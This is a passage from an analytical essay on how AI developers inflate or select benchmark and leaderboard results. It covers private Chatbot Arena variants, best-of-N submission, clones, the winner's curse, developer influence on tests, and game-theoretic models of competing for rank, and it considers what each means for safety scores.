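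A pass mark encourages some developers to manipulate their scores instead of making their models safer. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models manipulation as taking less effort than improvement but sometimes failing, while improvement always works. Developers close to the mark choose manipulation because they need only a little luck to pass. Moving the mark changes which developers are close to it, but whether any of them prefer improvement depends on how the two options compare in effort and effectiveness. If improvement takes too much effort, every developer who does either one chooses manipulation.

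## Selecting which models, results and test items count

A developer can also make its results look better by choosing what other people see. Even if every published score is accurate, the scores as a group can mislead. Suppose a developer has three versions of a model and tests each for safety in medicine, law and finance. Each version scores 90 in a different subject and 70 in the other two. If the developer publishes the three 90s under one product name, each score is accurate, but no single version achieved all three.

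Meta may have done something similar with its Llama 4 models in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### The best of several tries

In best-of-N submission, a developer tests N variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Suppose all the variants are equally good, so that their scores differ only by chance. If the chance part is normally distributed, its typical size is the standard error of a score. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one score lies less than x standard errors above the true level. The highest of N independent scores lies below x only if all N do, which has probability Φ(x)^N. The expected height of the best score, in standard errors, is the mean of that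 distribution:

e(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the normal density. The table converts e(N) into points for two tests. The first is a benchmark of 500 pass-or-fail items on which the model's true pass rate is 80%, so the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The second is a leaderboard whose scores have a standard error of 11 points.

| Variants tested | Expected highest score, in standard errors | Gain on the 500-item benchmark | Gain on the leaderboard |
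|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 25 |

The first few extra variants bring most of the gain, so a cap on their number has to be very low to achieve much.

The actual gain is smaller on a fixed benchmark because all the variants answer the same items, so the chance parts of their scores are correlated. A correlation of ρ multiplies the gain by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. A leaderboard that collects separate votes for each variant gives almost the full gain.

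Variants usually differ in quality as well, so picking the best one is partly ordinary product development. If their true levels have a standard deviation of τ and the standard error is σ, the winner scores on average e(N) · √(τ² + σ²) above the average variant, and τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead reflects real differences in quality. With ten equally good variants and a standard error of 11, the average lead is 17 points, all of it luck. If τ is 33 instead, the lead is 54 points, of which only about 5 are luck.

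### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that developers select in this way comes from Chatbot Arena, a capability leaderboard later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). The scores measure visitors' preferences and do not directly measure safety.

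*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, the researchers also collected 5,800 random battles from the site between January and March 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which the paper acknowledges had submitted models to the leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private model variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models. Academic laboratories had none. A developer could withdraw a variant without publishing its score. According to the paper's conference abstract, one developer tested 27 variants and then made a single model public, which ranked second.

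The scores of Meta's private variants are not public, so outsiders could not measure how much Meta gained from them. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain using variants with an average score of 1200. They give two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

They also submitted real models, including two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which they entered under different names without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The identical copies' scores had intervals of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% intervals. With that error, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average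 by chance, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The experiment is good evidence that chance alone can move a model several places, but we can't use it to estimate how much Meta gained.

Developers also got data from their private variants. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of the site's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. These shares differed partly because the site showed some models more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%.

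This data is valuable because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were submitted again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts on which a language model judges the answers. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, the knowledge test, the copy with the most Arena data did slightly worse than the one with none (65.9% against 66.5%). This is another case of training on the test task, but here the training data came from the leaderboard itself, and some developers received more of it than others.

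The operators also chose which models stayed. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the official list of retired models had only 47 names. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and close to 90% of open ones. Removing a model can change other models' ranks, because the leaderboard infers how two models compare from their results against common opponents. In a simulation with four models, the battles shifted from one kind of task to another, and model D was removed halfway. Model B beat D 90% of the time on the old tasks but only 20% on the new ones. With D gone, B kept its early wins, avoided the later losses and ranked too high. Singh and colleagues chose these win rates for the illustration, so the simulation doesn't establish how much removals distorted the real ranking.

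### The operators' reply and later rules

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, and that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard rather than 8.8%. The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

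The more important dispute is over the size of the gain. LMArena objected that the simulation simply drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary variance, though Singh and colleagues' text describes simulated battles and a fitted Bradley-Terry model. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, put the true effect at about a tenth of the claimed size. The operators estimate that a developer testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

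The operators' argument is stronger on this point. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is roughly what 3,000 votes should give. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Chance variation in the votes can't produce a spread that wide, so most of such a gain would reflect real differences in how much visitors liked the variants.

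Still, 11 points is a lot on a crowded leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. On the Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, that win rate implies a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place on average. Eleven points would therefore move a model nearly four places. LMArena also replied, correctly, that the intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, but Hays and colleagues note that the site didn't allow ties in its ranks.

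When variants really differ, the one that visitors like may not be the one that customers get. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the operators' complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In another post, he criticised the operators' first response to Singh and colleagues, which was that they published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison replied that a developer could still pick the best of dozens of variants, and that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how good the developer was at building models.

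New votes remove the luck from selection, provided that the old votes no longer count. If the site pools old and new votes, a variant that its developer chose after 3,000 votes still has 60% of its lucky lead after another 2,000. In their reply, the operators promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In their September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), they dropped that condition and labelled every score based on pre-release votes as preliminary.

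Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before its model is public to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena keeps a public list of retired models. It also shows public models about equally often, apart from adjustments such as extra head-to-head comparisons for new and leading models, whereas the 2025 policy favoured high scorers in general.

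Singh and colleagues had also asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time. The operators did neither. Arena's undated policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw what they don't want.

### Submitting copies in public

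Publishing every score would not end the advantage of multiple entries. Hays and colleagues model a leaderboard that lists every submitted model and has no private testing. In this setting, a developer still gains by submitting clones (extra copies of the same model) because readers look only at the developer's best rank.

A clone receives its own random votes, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. It also competes with every other model, including the original, which shifts all the fitted scores a little in one direction or the other. Hays and colleagues prove that this shift becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. The extra chance then outweighs the shift, provided that the model has a real but uncertain prospect of first place on some leaderboard its developer cares about. In the simplest case, ten developers have equally good models and each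 wins 10% of the time. If one of them submits five copies, it wins 5/14 of the time, or about 36%.

They then ran simulations that treated the Arena's published scores of January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. Some models rose by seven or more places with a single clone. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and long conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. The very best and very worst models gained little because few others had similar scores.

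A remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank requires each developer to rank its own models. The site fits the scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits identical copies A and B and ranks A first. If A scores 1190 and B scores 1210, B drops to 1190. If A scores 1210 and B scores 1190, nothing changes. In both cases the developer's best score is A's score, as if it had never submitted B. The developer has to rank its models before the votes come in, and the site doesn't need to identify copies.

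Hays and colleagues prove that, whatever rankings developers submit, a developer can gain at most a small amount over submitting each distinct model once. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. If the developers' rankings are also correct, the largest error in any score cannot grow. In the simulations, clones brought almost no benefit on average, though a few models still rose by up to about two places.

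The proofs assume that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, that every pair of models gets the same number of votes, and that developers submit everything at once. On a live leaderboard, a developer could enter one clone after another, ranking the newest on top each time, and stop when one scores well by chance. Developers may also have reasons to rank dishonestly. Suppose a developer's best model is closed and its second-best is open-weight, and only the open-weight one can win a leaderboard. If the developer ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model could pull the open-weight one down. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but the resulting rankings may contradict one another. A developer may also not know which of its models is better, so Hays and colleagues propose ignoring its ranking wherever the votes clearly separate two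 models.

### The winner's curse

The top score on a benchmark overstates the model's quality even when every developer submits one model and publishes its score, because the top model probably had some luck. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on 14 capability benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of somewhat fewer tasks than the benchmark has, ranked the models on that sample, and recorded how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled the average excess to the full number of tasks and used it to correct the top score.

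The corrections ranged from 0.09 percentage points on WildBench v2, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' shared score from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is only half the standard error of a single score, partly because all the models attempt the same tasks, so chance affects their scores in similar ways. But it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 models in a leading group whose order the test could not determine.

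The correction was tested by choosing a winner on one half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The winner's first score was too high by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73. Larger tests also reduce the expected overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. The correction accounts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. It can't account for variants that a developer tested and discarded, so best-of-N submission adds further bias.

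### Influence on the test itself

A developer may also be involved in making the test. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. According to Branford and Kraft, who rely on press reports, OpenAI and Epoch had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

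Branford and Kraft conclude that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. Their conclusion doesn't imply that o3's score was false, and they give no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer with early access to a test could keep such a promise and still benefit in ways that rivals without access cannot. It could prepare its model for the same type of problem, or use the test to choose among its own variants, which is best-of-N submission without a leaderboard operator to count the tries.

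Developers' employees also help to write shared tests. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA, for example, helped to write the AILuminate safety benchmark. They know how models fail, so a test written without them might well be worse. But they also know which hazards their own company's models handle well, and could favour those when choosing items.

A large developer can also affect a benchmark's standing by publicly endorsing or rejecting it. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a corrected version of an older test, and its scores became standard in model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the test increasingly contaminated and recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI retracted that recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*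 estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. It released its GPT-5.6 Sol model the same week, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports.

OpenAI audited 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. A model can still pass one if it happens to write what the faulty test expects, or if it saw the official solution in training. Because the best scores are about 81%, further progress could depend increasingly on such contamination.

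The choice of which problems to audit also affects scores. Auditing the problems that models fail is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, but it will miss tests that are too lenient, which let wrong solutions pass. Correcting only the overly strict tests raises scores. A company whose own models are scored on the benchmark chose which problems to audit.

None of this shows that OpenAI acted to protect its own ranking, and outsiders can't check its motives, though they can check whether a test rejects a correct program. A benchmark may deserve to be abandoned even when the company that says so has an interest in the outcome. This is still a problem for a shared metric, because one competitor's audit can change which test everyone uses, and results on the old and new tests aren't comparable.

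### What carries over to safety scores

These cases all concern capability, so they do not show how often developers select among safety results. The same arithmetic applies, however, whenever results vary by chance, someone chooses among them and readers see the best one. Safety tests can meet all three conditions. Developers run many of these tests themselves, so there may be no outside operator who knows how many variants they tried.

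Luck can distort a safety result more than the gain in points suggests, because readers usually care about the failure rate. A model that behaves safely in 98% of cases will fail about ten items on a 500-item test, with a standard error of about three. The best of ten equally safe variants will fail only about five if their luck is independent. This raises the score by 1 percentage point but halves the apparent failure rate. On tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer may prefer a low score, the same calculation gives the amount by which picking the lowest-scoring variant understates the capability.

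A developer can also choose which safety benchmarks to cite. Suppose it runs eight unrelated benchmarks on a model that is average for the industry, apart from independent variation in each result. If it reports only the best three results, they will average about 0.9 standard deviations above the industry mean. Stanford HAI found that developers seldom report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which suggests that they have a lot of freedom to choose which ones to cite.

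Developers can choose which benchmark to report in a way that flatters their model, even without a lucky score. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores tend to rise with capability, while WMDP scores tend to fall. The developer of a very capable model could therefore cite TruthfulQA, and the developer of a weak one could cite WMDP. Both scores would be accurate and flattering, but a customer could not compare the two models without the results the developers left out.

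## What competition on a common test does to the ranking

A developer that prepares its model for a shared test usually knows that its rivals are preparing too. Its gain depends on what they do, because its rank depends on how its score compares with theirs. Several papers from 2026 model this competition, all for capability rankings. Their reasoning applies to any score that is rewarded by rank, but they contain no evidence of how hard developers compete over safety scores.

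### A game played for rank

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe a benchmark as a game between an evaluator and several developers. Each developer has one model with a latent quality, θ, which all the developers know and the evaluator doesn't. The game has four steps:

1. The evaluator announces how much training on the test task, Δ, it will give every model before scoring it. On an ordinary benchmark, Δ is zero.
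2. The developers see Δ and choose, all at the same time, how much effort e to put into training for this test.
3. The evaluator scores the models. A model's score, v(θ, e + Δ), depends on its quality and on its total training for the test.
4. Each developer receives a reward R that depends only on its rank, and pays the cost of its effort, c(e).

A developer's payoff is therefore R − c(e). The evaluator wants the ranking to follow latent quality and developers to tune as little as possible. It does not control the rewards, which come from customers and publicity.

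Chen and colleagues assume that a better model scores higher after equal training, and that each further unit of training adds no more to the score than the last and costs at least as much. They also assume that the extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the score rises, so it is at least as great for a score of 90 as for a score of 80. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

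### An example with two developers

Suppose that A's model has a latent quality of 82 and B's has 80, and that

score = quality − 10 / (1 + training)

Without training for the test, A scores 72 and B scores 70. First place is worth 3 more than second, and each unit of effort costs 1.

If neither developer makes any effort, B can overtake A with an effort of slightly more than 0.25 and gain 3. A can then retake the lead with almost no effort, because its model needs less training to reach the same score. Each keeps raising its effort to pass the other until A's effort is about 1.22 and its score is 77.5. B would need an effort of more than 3 to beat that, which is more than first place is worth, so B does best to make no effort and accept second place. A would then win without any effort, so it cuts its effort to zero, and B can again overtake it with slightly more than 0.25. Whatever effort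 levels the two choose, at least one of them would do better by changing its own.

Chen and colleagues prove that developers can't settle whenever one of them would gain more in reward than it spends in effort by overtaking the rival directly above it. They also prove that if developers do settle, the ranking is correct. Suppose they settled with a weaker model ranked above a stronger one. The weaker model's developer must think the higher place is worth the effort. But the stronger model's developer could reach that place with no more additional effort, so it would want to move up, which contradicts the assumption that they had settled.

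Once the models are in the right order, the developer in last place gains nothing from training for the test and stops. The developer above it can then stay ahead without doing so and stops too, and so on up to the top. Therefore, in any equilibrium, nobody trains for the test.

From this, Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium. But they prove this only for benchmarks where overtaking takes little effort compared with the reward, and they don't measure the rewards on any real benchmark. That condition is most plausible where scores are close together, as on very easy or very hard tests. In two passages they attribute the lack of equilibrium to small differences in reward between ranks, but their theorem requires large ones. The developer just below the reward cutoff is the most tempted to overtake, which means the runner-up if only first place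 is rewarded, or the developer in eleventh place if the top ten receive the same reward.

The proof also applies only to developers that choose a definite amount of effort. If A and B can choose their effort at random, the example does have an equilibrium. In it, the two together spend an average of 1.22 competing for a prize of 3, and A, which has the better model, takes first place about 80% of the time. The ranking is then unstable but still informative.

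### How tuning by the evaluator changes the incentive

Tune-before-test is the training that the evaluator gives every model in step 1. It corrects for earlier training on the test task, and in this game it also acts as a deterrent. The table shows how much effort B would need in the example to overtake A if A made none.

| Tuning by the evaluator | Score of A | Score of B | Effort B needs to overtake |
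|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | Impossible |

The gap between the scores is always 2 points, but closing it takes more effort as both models near their ceilings. At about 1.65 units of tuning or more, overtaking A would take B at least as much effort as first place is worth. B therefore makes no effort, so A has no reason to make any.

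Chen and colleagues prove more generally that additional tuning never reduces the effort a developer needs to overtake a competitor. Once that effort is high enough for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is the one in which nobody trains for the test. The evaluator has to know roughly how developers weigh a higher rank against the effort of gaining it, but doesn't have to detect who trained for the test. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating how much tuning is enough from past score gaps and from the amount of fine-tuning that has changed rankings before.

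Researchers tested how much tuning it would take to change the ranking of five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its latent quality, tuned each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples, and fitted a curve to its accuracy. They then used the curves to calculate the smallest amount of further tuning that would let any model overtake the next larger one. Without prior tuning, 18 steps were enough. After 500 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model would need another 5,890 to reach the largest model's 91.0%. After 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 more.

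That last number is a projection to a training run more than 100 times as long as the longest in the experiment. It depends on the exact shape of the curves near their ceilings, where a small error makes a big difference. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The five models also come from one developer, and Chen and colleagues assume that all five had about the same preparation beforehand. Rival developers' models may well differ in their preparation.

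### How much depends on the assumptions

The game treats scores as exact, but real scores include random error. Suppose that each score in the example has a standard error of about 3.5 points, as on a test of roughly 150 questions. A little extra effort then slightly improves a developer's chance of first place instead of guaranteeing it. This can produce a stable state in which every developer inflates its score, which the exact version rules out. Without tuning, both developers make an effort of about 0.49, which raises both scores by 3.3 points. A comes first 66% of the time, the same as if neither had made any effort. One unit of tuning would still remove the incentive to inflate.

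Developers also release models one after another and learn about rivals largely from published scores, which test-specific effort may have inflated. The order of release can matter a lot. If A goes first in the original example, it does best to spend 1.22 and discourage B from competing. The table then shows 77.5 against 70, which is the right ranking but makes a gap of 2 points look like one of 7.5. If B goes first, neither spends anything, because B knows that A can answer any score B could profitably reach.

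Developers' costs also differ. Chen and colleagues argue that a game with different costs is equivalent to one with equal costs after a change of units. But after that change, a weaker model whose developer has lower training costs can outscore a stronger one at equal cost, which breaks their assumption that the better model scores higher after equal training. If B's effort costs a tenth as much as A's, and both choose at random as before, B ranks first about 55% of the time. Tuning still works, but the evaluator needs about 3.4 units of tuning instead of 1.65.

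The game also ranks one model per developer in a single table, whereas Hays and colleagues assume that developers care about several leaderboards. A model in twelfth place overall may be just behind the leader among open-weight models, so the evaluator would have to remove the incentive to overtake in every table that some developer cares about.

The assumption that quality is a single number carries over least well to safety. Chen and colleagues also allow several abilities, which they combine with weights specific to the benchmark. The equilibrium then ranks models correctly by that weighted sum, but tuning can't correct the test if the sum has little to do with safety. Safety benchmarks don't seem to share one underlying factor, since Ren and colleagues found that scores on some rise with general capability and scores on others fall.

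Finally, tuning a closed model requires its developer's cooperation. The need for suitable training data may be easier to avoid. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of the protocol that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set for the task. Two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the models differently before this training and much more consistently after it. This is encouraging, though two tests of similar skills could agree on a ranking and both be wrong. The method still trains each model, so testing a closed model still requires its developer's cooperation.

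### Tuning before a safety test

Chen and colleagues studied tune-before-test only on capability benchmarks. They warn that it may blur the difference between what a model can already do and how well it adapts during evaluation. This may be acceptable for a capability test, because the aim is to bring every model close to its best performance.

Tuning models before a test of behaviour could change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose two models refuse 95% and 80% of harmful requests as released. If the evaluator trains both on examples of good refusals, both might refuse 99%. The ranking would no longer reflect the difference that users encounter, because they use the released versions. The evaluator could instead tune on harmless material in the test's format. That might weaken some models' safeguards more than others', so the evaluator would have to test each model before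 and after tuning.

The protocol is better suited to tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer may want a low score on such a test, while the evaluator wants to know what the model could do if someone trained it further. Tuning every model on the task comes close to measuring that, and is especially relevant for open-weight models, which anyone can train. Where tuning is unsuitable, an evaluator can make preparation less useful by other means, for example by drawing questions at random from a large pool.

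### Whether a common test makes developers alike

In the game for rank, developers compete over scores while their models' underlying quality stays fixed, but a shared test may also influence what developers build. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) consider users who usually choose the best model for each task. Each developer has a fixed total of quality to divide among tasks and wants the highest win rate, the probability that users choose its model.

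In one of Donahue and Raghavan's examples, an existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks, and a newcomer has 12 points to distribute between them. If it puts 6 into each task, it wins 73% of the time on both. If it puts all 12 into one task, it wins 99% of the time there and 1% on the other, an average of 50%. A developer that wants to win often will therefore split the points evenly, and users end up with two similar models. By their formula, users would get a total quality of about 17.0 across the two tasks if the newcomer specialized, but only 11.5 with the even split.

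The result depends on how strong the newcomer is. A newcomer with 8 points wins 27% of the time if it splits them evenly and 48% if it specialises, so this weaker newcomer prefers to specialise. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a sufficiently strong newcomer always divides its quality so that it wins equally often on every task.

The proposed remedy, weighted win rate, multiplies the probability that users choose a model by the quality they then receive. In the 12-point example, the even split scores 4.4 per task and specialising averages 6.0, so the incentive reverses to favour specialising. A leaderboard could approximate this by asking voters to pick the better answer and then rate it.

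This remedy could make safety worse. Specialisation helps users because they can take each task to the model that does it best, but people who want help with something harmful can also choose among models, and will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. If one model refuses all dangerous biology requests but no cyberattack requests, and another does the reverse, an attacker with access to both can get help with either. It would be safer for models to have similar, broad safeguards, even if similar capabilities are worse for consumers.

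Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, also assume that developers seek a high win rate. The win rate changes gradually as a model improves, so overtaking a rival by a fraction of a point doesn't bring a sudden jump in reward. Developers can then settle on stable levels of investment if further investment brings sufficiently diminishing returns. Unlike Donahue and Raghavan, they let developers differ in how well they turn investment into each capability.

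Developers that are equally able to improve each capability have an equilibrium in which they build identical models. Developers with different strengths can build different ones. In one example, two capabilities have equal weight, and each developer is strong in a different one, where its investment returns four times as much as in the other. Each puts one unit into its strength and nothing into its weakness, because a small investment in the weakness would return 1/36 per unit but cost 1/18. In another example, the developers have very different strengths but still produce almost the same capability profile, because both concentrate on a capability that carries 65% of the weight. An evaluator's choice of weights can therefore lead dissimilar developers to build similar models.

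Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with LMArena data on 422 models from 59 organisations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. They looked at eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, and removed each developer's overall strength and each category's overall difficulty from the scores. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was relatively strong, or relatively weak, in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently strong in creative writing. These differences grew at first and then shrank, but the developers didn't all end up with the same strengths and weaknesses.

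With each new release, a developer tended to improve more in the categories where it had trailed its best rival by more. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement, a slope of 0.48. The estimate covers 12 developers, and the slope was positive for ten of them. Some catching up would appear even without real progress, because a score that was low by bad luck tends to rise the next time. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise alone doesn't explain the pattern.

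The whole field also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61% and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Adding more models to the table would itself produce some of this narrowing. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose by a factor of 2.4, so the narrowing didn't come only from a few companies releasing more models.

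Raman and colleagues don't claim the leaderboard caused any of these changes. Developers may have caught up because training methods spread, or because customers wanted the same things voters did.

### Why narrower gaps make a ranking fragile

When models are close together, a small amount of inflation can change their order. Suppose the twentieth model is 150 points behind the leader, so neighbouring models are about 8 points apart on average. A gain of 11 points, LMArena's estimate for 50 private variants, moves a model up one place. If the 150-point gap shrinks by 61%, neighbours are only about 3 points apart and the same gain moves a model up three places.

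The share of score variance that reflects quality also falls. If the share starts at 83% and all differences in quality shrink by 61%, it drops to 43%, even though developers inflate their scores no more than before.

Narrow gaps also make it easier to overtake a rival. In the two-developer example, B had to spend 0.25 to close a gap of 2 points. If A's quality were 81 instead of 82, B would have to spend only 0.11. Unless the rewards for rank also shrink, competition increases the incentive to inflate scores when gaps are narrow, which is when inflation damages the ranking most.

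Ranking two nearly equally safe models in the wrong order matters less to someone who only wants a good model, because choosing the wrong one does little harm. It matters more to developers whose sales depend on coming first, and to observers who read a change of leader as news about safety when two nearly equal models may just have swapped places.

### A simulated market

The models described so far leave out most of the people who react to scores. The simulation by Dave and colleagues includes customers, funders, a regulator and the media alongside six AI model providers, which divide their budgets among research, safety and product work over 40 rounds. In one run, the providers spent between about 10% and 44% of their budgets on safety, and their ranking changed repeatedly. The leading provider then had a critical incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round.

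The simulated benchmarks weight reasoning and coding more heavily than customers do, and late in a run they weight safety less heavily than customers do. Providers that follow the scores therefore become strong in reasoning. To test whether secrecy helps, Dave and colleagues replaced public benchmarks with private ones whose hidden items weighted the abilities somewhat differently. The gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened on the other three.

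One of the three, a clinical reasoning benchmark, mainly tests knowledge. The private version gave more credit for reasoning, where the providers were already strong, so their scores rose but customers were no more satisfied. Which benchmarks widened depended on what the providers had been rewarded for earlier. When Dave and colleagues applied the same change in weights to the providers' starting abilities, they got the wrong direction for three benchmarks.

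Hiding the tests had little effect on the providers' behaviour. In runs where fixed rules, not language models, made the decisions, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. The simulation can't show how a real private test would work, because Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves. Four of the 13 results changed direction when they considered only customers who cared a lot about safety.

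### Failures that the formal models omit

In the game by Chen and colleagues, a developer can improve its rank only by training its own model for the test. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, had already described a wider range of failures among parties that each pursue their own metric. He wrote about interacting AI systems and illustrated the failures with simple models, not data, but several of his examples involve people and companies. The failures fit competition on a benchmark quite well.

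Accidental steering occurs when several parties each push a system by an amount that would be harmless alone, but together push it past the point where the metric still tracks the goal. Fishing fleets in different regions can cause a collapse this way, although each sees only its local catch. The game for rank assumes that a test works the same way however many developers train for it. On a real benchmark, however, practice material published by several developers could end up in everyone's training data and make the test useless even for measuring developers that never set out to train for it.

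Another failure is poor coordination, in which parties with compatible goals waste resources by competing. Manheim's example is researchers who put so much effort into winning grants that they have less left for science. The rank game includes the money developers waste but not the work they neglect, because it treats latent quality as fixed.

The remaining failures involve deliberate exploitation. In adversarial optimisation, one party studies how another makes decisions and picks the cases that the other handles badly. A developer might do this by promoting a benchmark on which it knows its rivals are weak. Spoofing means supplying false evidence, as when a company posts fake reviews, and filtering means hiding true evidence, as when it discourages dissatisfied customers from writing reviews. Neither is possible in the rank game, because every developer enters one model and everyone sees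 its score. Manheim uses the term goal co-option for cases where one party gains control over a system that another relies on and changes the system's objective, data or output. For a benchmark, that could mean altering the scoring rule or the answer key.

Manheim acknowledges that his list leaves out parties that work together to manipulate a system. The equilibrium under tune-before-test doesn't account for them either, because it rules out only gains that one developer can make alone. Two developers that shared their training data and its cost might still find it worthwhile to overtake a third.

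## What observers can infer from scores and from silence

Inflated scores and hidden results mislead readers who take what they see at face value. Readers who consider why a developer did or didn't publish a score can correct for some of this. How well they can depends largely on how difficult or risky it would have been for a less safe developer to make the same claim.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable disclosure

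Cheap talk is a claim that anyone can make without effort or expense and nobody can check. If a chief executive announces that safety is the company's first priority, readers learn almost nothing, because the head of a careless company could say the same. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome. A developer that warns hospitals not to calculate doses with its model has little reason to lie, since wrong doses would hurt the developer too. But developers that compete on safety want readers to think well of their systems, whether or not those systems are safe.

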